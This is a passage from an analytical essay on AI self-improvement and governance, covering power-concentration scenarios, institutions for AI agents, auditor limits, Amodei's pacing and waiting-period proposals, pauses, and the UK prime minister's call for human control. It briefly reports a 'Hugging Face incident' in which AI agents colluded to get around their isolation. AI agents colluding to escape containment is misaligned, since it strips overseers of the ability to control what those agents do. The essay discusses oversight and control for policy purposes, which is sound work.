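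Chan and colleagues describe several ways to lose these checks. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. A few people with secret access to the best system could use it to influence key decision-makers. A government that automated its work would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. Even before anyone had a decisive lead, a country that expected to lose the race might attack first.

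The outcome may be milder. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses people at everything else, giving them time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the use of new technology, and competitors could catch up before the leader did much with its advantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman count on competition to help prevent a concentration of power, but also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Competition can help prevent such a concentration only while the competitors are close in ability.

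Hanson concluded that society has little reason to work on AI risk now unless it expects foom or wants to control all future generations. That seems too strong. If every company's systems improved ten times as fast, no company would necessarily dominate, but regulators and courts that take years to act would fall behind all of them.

### Rules for a crowd

Policy that prepares for one enormous mind could miss these more widespread problems and, Evans and colleagues warn, may aim to prevent a technology that never exists. They would put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because people know what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles, and agents could have similar roles with similar limits. Governments could also run AI systems that check other AI systems, such as a labour department's AI that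 examines a company's hiring software for discrimination.

The Hugging Face incident supports the view that groups of agents need rules of their own, because the agents worked together to get around their isolation. But all of those agents belonged to one company. A host system with a billion sub-minds could likewise act as a single power toward everyone else. Rules among its sub-minds might make it more reliable, but they wouldn't protect outsiders if the host could change them at any time.

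Outside checks also need auditors that can keep up with the systems they examine. An AI auditor somewhat weaker than the system it examines might still be useful, since checking work is often easier than doing it. It would be much less likely to succeed with a system that had the 43-fold advantage in the table. The proposals by Evans and colleagues therefore suit a world in which progress stays spread across many systems, and they may work only if something else keeps one system from pulling far ahead.

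### Delays, waiting periods and a call for human control

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if safety progress by January wasn't good enough.

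Six weeks of extra safety work postpones one successor but hardly slows the loop of AIs designing their successors, because the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, based on a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The extra safety work could still be valuable, but it wouldn't give the rest of the world much more time.

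In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a legal "speed limit" to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could make the period much longer.

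In Burtsev's model, the waiting period would lengthen the delay between making an improvement and using it in further research. In the earlier example, a lead could at most double every six months. With a 90-day wait, it could at most double every nine months, so over three years it could grow at most 16-fold instead of 64-fold. But the reproduction number would stay the same, so a loop strong enough to accelerate would keep accelerating.

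The AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. By the same method, that version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout.

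Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts they would have much force. A company could write a risk report that met the rules without revealing much, and he reports that the evaluators already inside companies haven't received everything employees can see. Such measures wouldn't slow the loop unless someone acted on the findings, but they could show whether it was accelerating,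 particularly if companies had to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, as Chan and colleagues propose.

Rivals limit how far one company or country can slow down alone. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month American lead over China, though less than half of a twelve-month one. Amodei therefore rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will probably require many years of slower progress, which no American lead could cover. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

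A pause on AI research would stop the loop for as long as it lasted, if governments could detect cheating. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify agreements to pause and to halt particular research jobs in data centres. They also warn that a government could misuse this power to slow every company except a favoured one.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand on the day of Amodei's announcement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said humans must always keep control of AI systems, and that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

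Taken literally, Burnham's principle would forbid a system from designing its successor alone. It would still allow the process companies already had, in which agents do much of the work and people approve the results. It would hardly slow that process unless the compact required people to understand what they approved, rather than just sign it.

The summit is planned for November 2027, but Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. He would also need the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based. In September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).
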